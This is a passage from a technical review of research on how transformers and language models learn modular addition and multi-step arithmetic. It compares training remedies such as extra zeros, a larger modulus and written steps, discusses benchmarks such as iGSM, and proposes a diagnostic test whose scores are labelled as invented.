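For N operands modulo q, the factor (1 − 1/q)^N is the share of ordinary sums that contain no zeros. With 16 operands modulo 257 it is 94%, so the test error is at least 94% of the error rate on sums without zeros.

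The bound assumes that the model makes errors on sums without zeros and does not show that training with zeros causes them. The training data also includes sums without zeros. With 16 operands modulo 257, they make up about 14% of the data, so ε can be at most about seven times δ. With 128 operands, they make up only about 3%, so ε could be up to 35 times δ. Training with zeros could therefore do more harm on long sums, although Saxena and colleagues' models still scored 96% on them.

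Kikuchi and colleagues change some of the training labels rather than the inputs. With probability r, the label is the sum modulo Kq instead of modulo q, where K is a whole number greater than 1. For example, if q = 23, the operands range from 0 to 22 with either modulus. The sum 20 + 17 + 22 + 15 is 74, which wraps three times modulo 23 and gives the label 5. With K = 4, the larger modulus is 92, so the sum doesn't wrap and the label is 74.

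If each residue has its own token, the model needs an answer token for each number from 0 to 91. The input doesn't show whether the label will be 5 or 74, so the model learns to divide its probability between them. In the test, only the tokens from 0 to 22 count, and 5 is the most probable of these. If residues are points on a circle, the model outputs one point for each modulus, and only the point for modulo 23 counts.

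Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the benefit to fewer wraps. With K = 4 and r = 0.4, the average number of wraps falls to 70% of its usual value, close to the two thirds achieved by adding extra zeros. The independence proof suggests another reason. When K = 4, an operand below q can move the sum by at most a quarter of a turn on the larger circle, so a model that ignores this operand can still find roughly the right part of the circle.

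The average position of one random operand on this larger circle is 0.90 from the centre. If a model ignores m operands, its lowest possible squared error is therefore 1 − 0.90²ᵐ. For 16 operands, this gives:

| Operands used | Lowest loss, modulo q | Lowest loss, modulo 4q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

The larger modulus thus rewards a model for each additional operand it learns to use, which the original modulus does not.

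In Kikuchi and colleagues' experiments with one million training examples, this method gave more exactly correct answers than extra zeros:

| Form of the residues | Operands | Modulus | Extra zeros | Larger modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 16 | 31 | 80.7% | 98.9% |
| Tokens | 16 | 97 | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| Tokens | 16 | 257 | 0.4% | 21.7% |
| Points on a circle | 16 | 257 | 63.8% | 99.4% |
| Points on a circle | 64 | 257 | 23.4% | 81.1% |

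The abstract of the same paper gives a more striking comparison for 64 operands modulo 974,269. With the larger modulus, 97.0% of answers were off by at most 5% of 974,269 after training on 100,000 examples, compared with 9.5% with extra zeros. Guessing would score about 10%, since a margin of 5% on each side covers a tenth of the circle. However, the paper's results table lists these two figures for 128 operands and one million examples. For 64 operands and one million examples, it lists 97.8% and 55.8%. The larger modulus does better in either case, but the size of its lead at 64 operands is uncertain.

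Most of this advantage disappears with more data, so the main benefit is that the model needs fewer examples. With ten million examples and 64 operands, the table gives 100.0% for the larger modulus and 98.5% for extra zeros.

Neither the larger modulus nor the extra zeros work with every network design. Kikuchi and colleagues tried both on 16 variants, using sums of eight numbers modulo 97. The larger modulus did better in 14 of them. In the other two, extra zeros produced the highest scores of all, 97.2% and 98.5%, while the larger modulus scored only 17.5% and 14.2%. Both of those networks used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

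The larger modulus also needs suitable values for K and r, which Kikuchi and colleagues chose by trying 24 combinations on a small dataset. The full training runs took between one minute and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

Both methods are designed for long sums, whereas a step in a reasoning test usually has two operands. Two residues modulo 23 add to at most 44, so with K = 2 the extra label would be their ordinary sum, which a pretrained model can usually compute already. Kikuchi and colleagues did not test whether such labels would help a model learn the reduction modulo 23.

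### Written steps

Training a model to write down the result after each addition splits a long sum into short ones. For 9 + 20 + 15 + 8 modulo 23, it would write 6, 21 and 6. Each result depends only on the previous result and the next operand, and each addition requires subtracting 23 at most once. The training loss covers every written result, so the model can improve at single additions before it gets any complete sum right.

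Writing out the steps also gives the model more useful practice per example. A sum of 16 operands modulo 257 has far too many possible inputs for a training set to cover, but its steps are 15 additions, each from a table of 66,049 pairs. By the coverage formula, 10,000 such problems contain about 90% of the pairs.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared training models to answer directly with training them to write out the steps, using running sums of 15, 20 and 25 operands. They trained four-layer transformers 30 times in each setting and counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of the final answers right. Models trained to answer directly failed, while those trained with written steps learned the task and also did well on test sums whose totals were distributed differently from those in training.

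Tsilivis and colleagues cite a proof by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki that a transformer can efficiently learn the parity of a hidden subset of bits if its training data includes written steps.

A model trained to write out steps still needs enough examples and the right operands. Ootani's tiny scratchpad model failed even though its training problems contained most of the possible products. The chain may also have to be almost complete. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained three-layer transformers on 20-operation expressions modulo 11, a task Feng and colleagues had designed for their work on chain of thought. Each training text contained the problem, the first L steps of the solution and the final answer, so the model had to do the remaining operations at once.

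Models that wrote short chains of steps did poorly, and accuracy rose with chain length, jumping sharply between 18 and 19 steps. At 19 and 20 steps, the models did as well on their own as they did with a checker that had the correct solution. With the checker, the model generated 16 candidates for each step, and the checker accepted only valid ones.

After 18 steps, the model has two operations on three numbers left, and after 19 it has one operation on two numbers. Gai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra expressive power of a longer chain, but this doesn't easily explain a jump so close to the end. With three residues modulo 11, four choices for each operator and two ways of placing the brackets, there are only about 43,000 cases. A network with 2.5 million weights, like the one in this experiment, should be able to represent all of them, so the more likely obstacle is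 learning them from the training examples.

### Intermediate results without written steps

Training can teach a model intermediate results even when a test requires it to answer without writing steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on products of two four-digit numbers.

Every digit of such a product comes from a sum modulo 10. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, the total in a middle column can reach 350, which wraps 35 times modulo 10.

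Bai and colleagues call their ordinary training method fine-tuning, although their networks started from random weights. A two-layer transformer trained this way on 80,800 examples got less than 1% of the products right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, because it learned the first digit and the last three but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better. But much larger models can, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights, by Zhen Yang and others, that levelled off at 95%.

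The first remedy added an extra loss to the usual one. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear predictor to two attention heads and trained it to output each column's total, including the carry, before reduction modulo 10. For 12 × 34, these totals are 8, 10 and 4, which the model never writes in its answer. With the extra loss, the same two-layer network got 99% of the products right.

Training on column totals, like training on the sum modulo Kq, gives a model credit for partial progress. If the model leaves out one small product, its total is only slightly wrong, even though the final digit may be completely different. The method also resembles an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in which a network learned parity from images once the labels included the slope of each line. In both cases, the researchers had to know the intermediate values and include them in training.

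The other remedy starts with written steps and gradually removes them. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of working from each training example after every pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got every test product right without writing any steps. Yuntian Deng and others, who developed the method, used it on a pretrained 12-layer GPT model, so the method isn't limited to networks trained from scratch.

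The network that learned by this method stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them later. It also represented digits with Fourier features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Bai and colleagues found no clear pattern of this kind in the network that failed.

Tsilivis and colleagues used the same method on modular sums. Gradually removing the written steps often produced models that answered ordinary test sums directly and almost perfectly. Even one-layer transformers sometimes succeeded. With the same number of weights, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, which suggests that the models did not simply carry out one written step per layer.

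When the totals followed an unfamiliar distribution, these models were less accurate than models with written steps. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on that distribution fell as they removed more of the steps. A model can therefore answer ordinary test sums almost perfectly without learning a method that works for every input.

Runs with prime moduli also failed more often, and 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split addition under a composite modulus into smaller additions. Modulo 15, for example, it can add modulo 3 and modulo 5, then combine the results. They prove that the network width needed grows with the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors, which is 8 for 15 (3 + 5) and 11 for 11. The argument doesn't explain why 16 was easier than 11 or 13, because 16 is a power of a prime and can't be split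 this way. The comparison stopped at 17, and it is unclear how the method would work for iGSM's prime modulus of 23.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that removing the steps works for parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. The network in the proof has a built-in function that turns a total into 0 or 1, depending on whether it is even or odd, so it only has to learn which bits to add. The proof therefore supports the method for finding the operands, but it doesn't cover learning the wrap-around.

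Removing the steps gradually may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a fixed mixture of examples that showed anywhere from none of the steps to all of them, and each example stated how long the answer should be. The same model could then answer directly or write out every step. When it wrote out every step, it could do better on unfamiliar totals than models trained by gradual removal.

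### Embeddings from another network

With two operands, a network often fits its training pairs quickly but takes much longer to generalize. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, found that this delay depends heavily on how the network represents the residues at the start. They trained networks without attention on 25% of the pairs modulo 113, using four different encodings:

| Encoding of each residue | Generalization |
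|---|---|
| A separate code with no information about its size | After a long delay |
| A text embedding from OpenAI | After a long delay |
| Binary digits | Gradual, during training |
| Positions on circles that fit the modulus | As soon as the network fitted its training pairs |

The text embedding contains general information about numbers, but using it did not remove the delay. This is consistent with evidence that language models learn features suited to base 10, which don't fit a modulus such as 113.

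Researchers usually don't know the best encoding for a new task, so Xu and colleagues obtained one by training a small network first. Once that network reached 30% held-out accuracy, they copied its embedding into an eight-layer transformer through an additional linear layer. The transformer then generalized with little delay. Training both networks took 74 seconds, including less than three for the small network, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone.

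Embeddings taken from the small network before it had started to generalize did not give the larger network the same benefit. Xu and colleagues tested the method only on tasks that networks eventually learn anyway. It saves training time, but the experiments don't show that it would help a network learn a task when it has too few training pairs.

Embeddings can also be transferred from a different operation. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took embeddings from one-layer transformers that had generalized modulo 97 and kept them fixed while training new networks. Addition embeddings made subtraction faster to learn, and subtraction embeddings did the same for addition. But multiplication embeddings hindered learning of addition and subtraction, and embeddings from either of those operations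 hindered learning of multiplication. In some of these combinations, the new network failed to generalize even when trained on 90% of the pairs.

In another experiment, Furuta and colleagues trained only new input and output embeddings and kept the rest of the transformer fixed. Training on addition then helped with multiplication, and vice versa, when the training set was small. This fits Nguyen's finding that networks multiply by adding discrete logarithms. The two operations need different embeddings because they order the residues differently on the circles, but the same layers can add the angles for both.

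Subtraction was an exception. Networks had trouble learning when their fixed layers came from a subtraction model, even if the new task was also subtraction. Embeddings and layers that work for one operation may therefore be a poor starting point for a test such as Mano, which mixes all three operations.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on where training fails, and some remedies also change what the test measures.

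| Problem | Possible remedies | Answer in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss stays flat on long sums | Extra zeros or a larger modulus for some labels | Direct |
| The training loss stays flat on long sums | Written steps | With steps |
| The model needs intermediate results but must answer directly | An extra loss on running sums, or steps that training gradually removes | Direct |
| The model fits its training pairs but gets new ones wrong | More pairs, or longer training with weight decay | Direct |
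| The model generalizes, but only after a long delay | More pairs, or an embedding from a network that has begun to generalize | Direct |
| The model adds correctly but uses the wrong operands | More varied problems and text templates | Direct |

Extra zeros, a larger modulus and a transferred embedding change only the training, so the test can keep the same problems and still measure direct answers. Comparing two models is fair only if both were trained with the same changes, because a difference in training data could otherwise look like a difference in ability.

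When the model writes out its steps, the same problems test whether it can carry out single operations in the right order. A high score then isn't evidence that the model could give the answer directly. This matters for Mano, which is meant to test calculation without written steps, but not for iGSM, where the model writes out its solution anyway.

Models trained with an extra loss, or with intermediate steps that are gradually removed, still give the answer directly, but the training data supplies the method. If they succeed, we know that the network can carry out the calculation internally, but not that it could have found the method from problems and answers alone. Tests of these models should also include sums with unusual totals, since the models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained by removing steps often failed on them.

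A model that can run code can solve the modular sum without any of this training, but this changes the test, because the model only has to write the right expression. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models may be using such tools when they multiply long numbers correctly, so a test of direct calculation has to rule out tool use. On iGSM, a calculator that performs one operation at a time could help by removing arithmetic errors, leaving the model to trace which quantities depend on which. A full program could also do part of the tracing, by storing each quantity under its name and looking it up when a later line needs it.

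## What does a failure or a success say about symbolic ability?

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether a model failed at reading, looking up variables, choosing operations or calculating. A right answer doesn't prove symbolic ability either, because the model may have memorised the sums it needed or made a mistake that didn't change the final answer.

### Separating the formula from the calculation

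*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scored two of these skills separately in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It used GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and SVAMP, whose one-step problems sometimes include irrelevant numbers.

In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The table shows the four forms of this problem that a model could be given. The last column gives the average gain on GSM8K when four of the models wrote a chain of thought.

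| Form | Question | Answer | Gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The story with its numbers | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Formula with numbers | The story with its numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Formula with letters | The story with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

On GSM8K, models that answered without writing out steps were better at writing the formula than at calculating its value. Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation is mainly what limits these direct answers, and that writing out steps helps mostly with calculation.

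However, when answering directly, Llama-3 8B gave the right formula with letters for only 45.7% of the problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. These scores may understate how well the models understood the problems. When Llama-3 8B wrote out its steps, it solved at least 64.8% of the original problems but gave the right formula with letters for only 56.7%. Putting a whole solution into one formula is apparently a separate skill, although Cheng and colleagues note that the models may have seen some of the original problems in training.

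On SVAMP, by contrast, even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated well, often better than they wrote formulas. "Calculation" on GSM8K therefore means doing several operations at once without writing down the steps. A single sum modulo 23 is closer to SVAMP, except that the model may never have learned to take the remainder.

Other evidence suggests that mistakes in single operations rarely cause models to fail when they write out their steps. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests whether models can still solve GSM8K problems after the names and numbers are changed. In a separate check, Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium were nearly perfect at additions with up to four digits, and Gemma2-9B was also very accurate on calculations taken from its own solutions. Bad arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain these models' errors on the altered problems.

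Larger numbers can make calculation the limiting factor again. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) had models write a formula for a GSM8K problem and then apply it to a second problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas out of 214. Of the 191 matching second problems, it solved 181 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with numbers from a much wider range.

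The same experiment shows that a final-answer score can hide a difference between models. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

Using patching on one-step problems with numbers up to 50, Cheng and colleagues also found the two skills at different depths inside Llama-3 8B. The model identified the operation around layers 13 and 14, brought in the operands at layers 15 and 16, and calculated from layer 18. When they copied vectors from a story about x − y into a story about 5 + 3, the model's answer shifted towards 2, the result of 5 − 3. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues also found the ordinary sum behind the model's answers about months.

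### Does modulus 23 keep calculation out of a test?

In a follow-up paper on iGSM, Ye and colleagues write that modulus 23 removes "arithmetic difficulties" and leaves only the logical part of each problem.

Many failures of models trained on iGSM are planning errors, which a different modulus would not remove. Ye and colleagues looked for the first wrong quantity in each failed solution and examined the model's internal state at that point. In many cases, that state marked the quantity as ready to compute when it was not.

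A later check by Puduppully and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used a program to check their own iGSM model's written solutions to 4,096 problems at each of five lengths, from 15 to 23 operations. They found 2,018 solutions that were invalid but reached the correct answer. The program could not parse 807 of these and found no arithmetic errors in the other 1,211.

Counting errors only among correct answers could understate how common arithmetic errors are, because bad arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong. But 407 answers were correct despite a wrong value that came from using the wrong quantity. In 348 of these, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. If arithmetic errors were nearly as common as wrong-quantity errors, some correct answers should have contained them too.

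A counterargument is that a model also has to learn arithmetic modulo 23. Allen-Zhu built another test, the Mano task, on this requirement, using the 1,587 entries in the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables as the facts a model must know. The arithmetic therefore cannot be negligible for every model.

The amount of training largely resolves this disagreement. Puduppully and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 steps with 512 new problems per step, or about 51 million problems. Even if each problem involved only one calculation, each of the 1,587 table entries would appear about 32,000 times on average.

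A short fine-tuning run, by contrast, can leave out some entries entirely. If it used 1,000 problems with five calculations each, spread evenly over the three tables, about 4% of the entries would never appear. A model that stored only the entries it had seen would then lack at least one entry it needed in about 58% of problems with twenty calculations. A low score could therefore come from gaps in the model's arithmetic even if it planned every step correctly.

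Ye and colleagues took a similar precaution with GPT-4, which they had not trained on iGSM. They gave it worked examples and reduced the modulus to 5, but it still could not solve problems with more than ten operations. This failure is better evidence of a planning problem than a failure modulo 23 would have been.

When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to give only the answer, it solved every test problem with up to four operations, 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with fifteen. Because a direct answer depends on both planning and calculation, these scores alone cannot show which failed first.

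### Fine-tuning as a measure of ability

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out what it can already do, because a prompt may fail to bring out a skill the model has, and a few hundred examples can make the task clear. But a model can also fail because the training was too short or used too few examples, and it can succeed because the training taught it something new.

A 2024 dispute illustrates the difficulty. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, a forum post from that year by Olli Järviniemi and a co-author who writes as meemi, tested whether GPT-3.5 could work on two calculations at once without writing any steps. The prompt listed two functions, f and g, each of which reordered the numbers from 1 to 6. The model had to apply each function up to twice and add the results. For example, if f turns 3 into 1 and 1 into 5, and g turns 5 into 3 and 3 into 6, then f²(3) + g²(5)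 is 5 + 6 = 11.

Järviniemi and meemi fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 900 examples through OpenAI's service. The model learned f(x) + g(y) almost perfectly but never learned f²(x) + g²(y), despite several attempts to make the task easier. In another test it learned to add at least 50 numbers, so the addition itself was not the obstacle. The researchers took the results as preliminary evidence that GPT-3.5 does little parallel reasoning.

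The order of the functions also made an unexplained difference. The model had some success when it applied f once and g twice, but none when it applied f twice and g once. Both tasks need the same number of lookups, so a limit on the total number of steps can't explain the difference.

A reader objected that the fine-tuning service could be at fault. OpenAI had not said how the service worked, and its low price suggested a cheap method such as LoRA, which the reader thought was poor at teaching new skills. The reader proposed putting many examples into a prompt instead. If the model then succeeded, the fine-tuning service would be the problem.

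Järviniemi and meemi replied that they had already tried this. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got about 60% right when applying one function twice, but it failed even on f(x) + g(y). Fine-tuning therefore improved the model well beyond what prompting achieved. They said they meant to bring out existing abilities rather than teach new ones, but admitted that the line between the two is unclear. They also tried full fine-tuning on open models but didn't have enough memory for a proper test.

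The reply shows that the service worked to some extent, but not that it worked as well as full fine-tuning. Another experiment makes it less likely that the service was generally broken. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to add in base 9. Without fine-tuning or examples, GPT-3.5 solved about 9% of three-digit problems. After fine-tuning on about 343,000 sums, it got 99.98% of new ones right.

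That training set was almost 400 times as large as the forum study's. If Järviniemi and meemi had spread their 900 examples evenly over the nine combinations of f and g, each combination would have had 100. Two functions on six numbers allow up to 18.7 million problems. Too little data is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as a limit on parallel reasoning, although base-9 addition is also much closer to what the model already knew.

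A high score after fine-tuning may also depend on how the questions are written. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on ordinary addition, then replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of the sums right with digits, but accuracy fell as low as 7.51% with symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy with digits but usually not with symbols. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, carried over to symbols somewhat better but often reached lower accuracy with digits.

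Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of following a rule. Their other evidence includes thousands of cases in which a model got A + B right and B + A wrong. The result with symbols is harder to interpret because the model has to translate every symbol before it can add. It could fail at looking up the symbols, which is a form of variable binding, rather than at the addition.

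### Right answers from wrong steps

When a model writes out its solution, researchers can check the steps as well as the final answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main iGSM model only on valid solutions. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid solution rose from 0.5% at 15 operations, the upper limit of its training, to 31.6% at 23 operations.

In 234 of the 750 invalid solutions with correct answers at 23 operations, the model used the wrong quantity but the result happened to be right. A small modulus makes such coincidences more likely, since two unrelated quantities often share a value when only 23 values are possible. Other matches arise because an iGSM problem defines one quantity as equal to another. A score based only on final answers counts all of these solutions as correct.

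A solution can also look right but have no bearing on the answer. One model was trained on problems paired with solutions to other problems. Its solutions were always invalid, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems with up to fifteen operations. A model trained to write no solution scored 88%, so the first model probably calculated its answers directly and gained nothing from its written solutions.

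The length of a solution can mislead in a similar way. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed unnecessary quantities, and took this as a sign that the models plan ahead. But every training solution was as short as possible. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training solutions were as short as possible.

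They also changed the question while leaving the rest of the problem as it was. In iGSM's training problems, the question is always about the last quantity in the chain. When the question was about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems. Most of the extra steps led towards the original question, so part of the apparent planning was a habit of working towards the end of the chain. But more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, which is hard to explain by that habit alone.

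### Memorised tables and missing blocks

With a small modulus, a model can get every sum right by memorising the whole table. Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables can still show understanding by using them in a long calculation. Similarly, Hu and colleagues count a method as rule-based if it relies on a limited set of basic facts that the training data can easily cover. By this definition, a model that has memorised 529 sums can still solve iGSM problems by rules.

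Memorisation matters a great deal for a claim about addition itself. Barman, Naim and Asher base their argument on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have learned addition or "quus", which gives the same results for those numbers and 5 for everything else. No finite set of correct answers can show which they learned. The puzzle is less severe under one fixed modulus, because there are finitely many possible sums and a researcher can test them all. Researchers still have to decide which sums to keep out of training.

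Test sums are usually chosen at random. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes the test too easy, because almost every test sum then has close neighbours in the training data. For 56 + 56, the model may have seen 55 + 56 and 56 + 57. They therefore removed a whole square of neighbouring pairs from the training data.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 124 million weights, learned addition modulo 113 through fine-tuning. After training on a random 70% of the pairs, it got all the held-out sums right. This took 100 passes through the data, many more than in an ordinary run.

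They then trained the model again without the 441 pairs in which both operands were between 46 and 66, which form a square in the table of all pairs. The training set now contained more than 95% of all pairs, and each of these operands still appeared with 92 others. The model got sums near the edge of the missing square right but failed on those in the middle. A larger version of GPT-2 failed in the same way, as did models trained with other squares removed.

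Next, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with the small transformers that Zhong and colleagues had used to study the clock and pizza methods. These networks add modulo 59, and they generalize perfectly when trained on a random 80% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues instead left a square containing about 8% of the pairs out of training. All five networks gave wrong answers for pairs in that square.

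This is strong evidence that a good score on random held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a method that works everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the networks that scored well, because the holes appeared in other networks, trained on different data. By removing frequencies, Nanda and colleagues showed that a network trained on random pairs can depend on a general method. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that training may not produce such a method when a whole region is missing from the training data.

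Larger pretrained models handled missing squares better, at least for addition in base 9:

| Model | Missing square | Accuracy inside the square | Accuracy with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | About 20 by 20 | 30.2% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | About 300 by 300 | 97.5% | 99.98% |

A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had no clear hole either, although it made errors along certain diagonals in both the training and test regions. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back. They suggest that pretraining gave the model a bias suited to ordinary digits rather than a general ability to learn rules.

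Hu and colleagues also count GPT-3.5 as relying on similar cases, because its few errors clustered in one part of the square. This seems too strict, since the model got nearly all of the roughly 90,000 sums in that square right, even though none of them were training examples and most were far from any. A mostly general method that fails more often in one region fits this result better. Their study doesn't include a comparable test of a large pretrained model on modular addition.

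Writing out steps changed which problems the model failed on. On ordinary addition, with 20-wide squares of problems left out of training, GPT-2 failed on sums such as 47 + 48 but got 42 + 43 right. Training often included adding 4 + 4 in the tens column, as 42 + 43 requires, but never 4 + 4 plus a carry, as 47 + 48 requires. When a model writes out steps, researchers should therefore check which single steps are missing from the training data, as well as which complete problems.

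### A test that separates the faults

These results suggest a test that varies one thing at a time. The following design uses modulus 23, and all the scores in it are invented. It combines two kinds of operand with two kinds of sum:

| Operands | Plain sum | Sum modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Given | 17 + 19 is 36 | 17 + 19 is 13 |
| One looked up (a = 4, b = 17, c = 9) | b + 19 is 36 | b + 19 is 13 |

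A marker in each question indicates whether the model should give the plain or the modular sum. The operand it looks up is a stated value, because using the result of an earlier sum would add a second reduction to the modular question but not to the plain one. Faults in the lookup and the addition are probably separate, since Exoo and colleagues found that the two steps used different parts of their network.

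The design keeps two groups of pairs out of training in all four forms. The first is the 64 pairs whose operands are both between 8 and 15. The second is 64 pairs chosen at random from the rest, with mirrored pairs such as 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 kept together. This leaves 401 pairs for training, or 76%. A model that had only memorised the training set would score about 77% on a test that drew pairs from the whole table.

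Each held-out pair appears in 16 different texts, which gives about 1,000 questions for every score. If a model guesses each answer independently, its expected accuracy modulo 23 is 4.35%. The standard error for 1,000 questions is √(0.0435 × 0.9565 / 1,000), or 0.64 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would therefore score between 3.1% and 5.6%.

This chance band has two weaknesses. A model may give the same answer every time it sees the same pair, which leaves only 64 independent guesses, and it could then get six of them (9%) right by luck. The answers in the block are also uneven. Eight of the 64 sums equal 23, which is 0 mod 23, so always answering 0 would score 12.5%. Researchers should report the score from always giving the most common answer next to the chance band.

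The next table shows invented results for five models, averaged over ten training runs each.

| Pairs | Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Given, modulo 23 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random hold-out | Given, plain | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Random hold-out | Given, modulo 23 | 53% | 5% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Random hold-out | Looked up, plain | 98% | 98% | 36% | 97% | 98% |
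| Random hold-out | Looked up, modulo 23 | 52% | 5% | 36% | 40% | 96% |
| Block | Given, modulo 23 | 44% | 5% | 97% | 97% | 11% |

Each pattern points to a different fault:

- **Model A never subtracts 23.** It always gives the plain total, which is correct for the 53% of pairs outside the block that don't wrap, and for 44% of those inside it. Scoring wrapped and unwrapped sums separately would confirm this, with about 0% for the first and 100% for the second.
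- **Model B has memorised its training pairs.** It can add and look up variables, but it has no general method for the modulus. More pairs or longer training may help.
- **Model C uses the wrong operands.** Picking one of the three variables at random would give the right value a third of the time, and a wrong variable would have the same value in one case out of 23. Together, these make 36%.
- **Model D can look up variables and reduce sums, but not in the same problem.** If the two skills worked independently, it would score about 96% on looked-up modular sums. More training on complete problems would be a sensible remedy to try.
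- **Model E depends on neighbouring pairs.** It generalizes to random held-out pairs but fails in the block, where it does no better than always answering 0.

If we had only the scores for looked-up modular sums, C and D would seem to have the same problem. A would seem better than both, even though it has not learned modular addition at all.

Wrong answers can also help identify the mistake. If b + 19 should be 13 modulo 23 but the model answers 36, it skipped the reduction. If it answers 0, it may have added 4, the value of a, instead of b. A single answer of 0 proves little, because a random error matches the sum for a particular wrong variable about once in 22 times. A few hundred wrong answers would show a clear pattern.

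Averages can also hide differences between training runs. The same training can succeed in some runs and fail in others, as it did in Ootani's experiments, so researchers should report every run and the share that succeed. Even large training sets do not remove this variation. Two iGSM models that Puduppully and colleagues trained with the same recipe scored 58.0% and 47.3% on problems with 23 operations.

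As an extra check on a pretrained model, researchers could fine-tune one copy with the residues written as ordinary numbers and another with them written as 23 unfamiliar symbols. If only the first copy filled in the missing block, its success would depend on what it had learned about numbers in pretraining. Renaming the residues should make no difference for a model trained from scratch, since every symbol starts out equally unfamiliar.

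A researcher who only wants to measure planning should include all 529 pairs in the training data many times, instead of holding out a block of them. The researcher can then test the model on problem structures that were not in training, as iGSM does, and score it separately on single sums to confirm that it makes almost no arithmetic errors.
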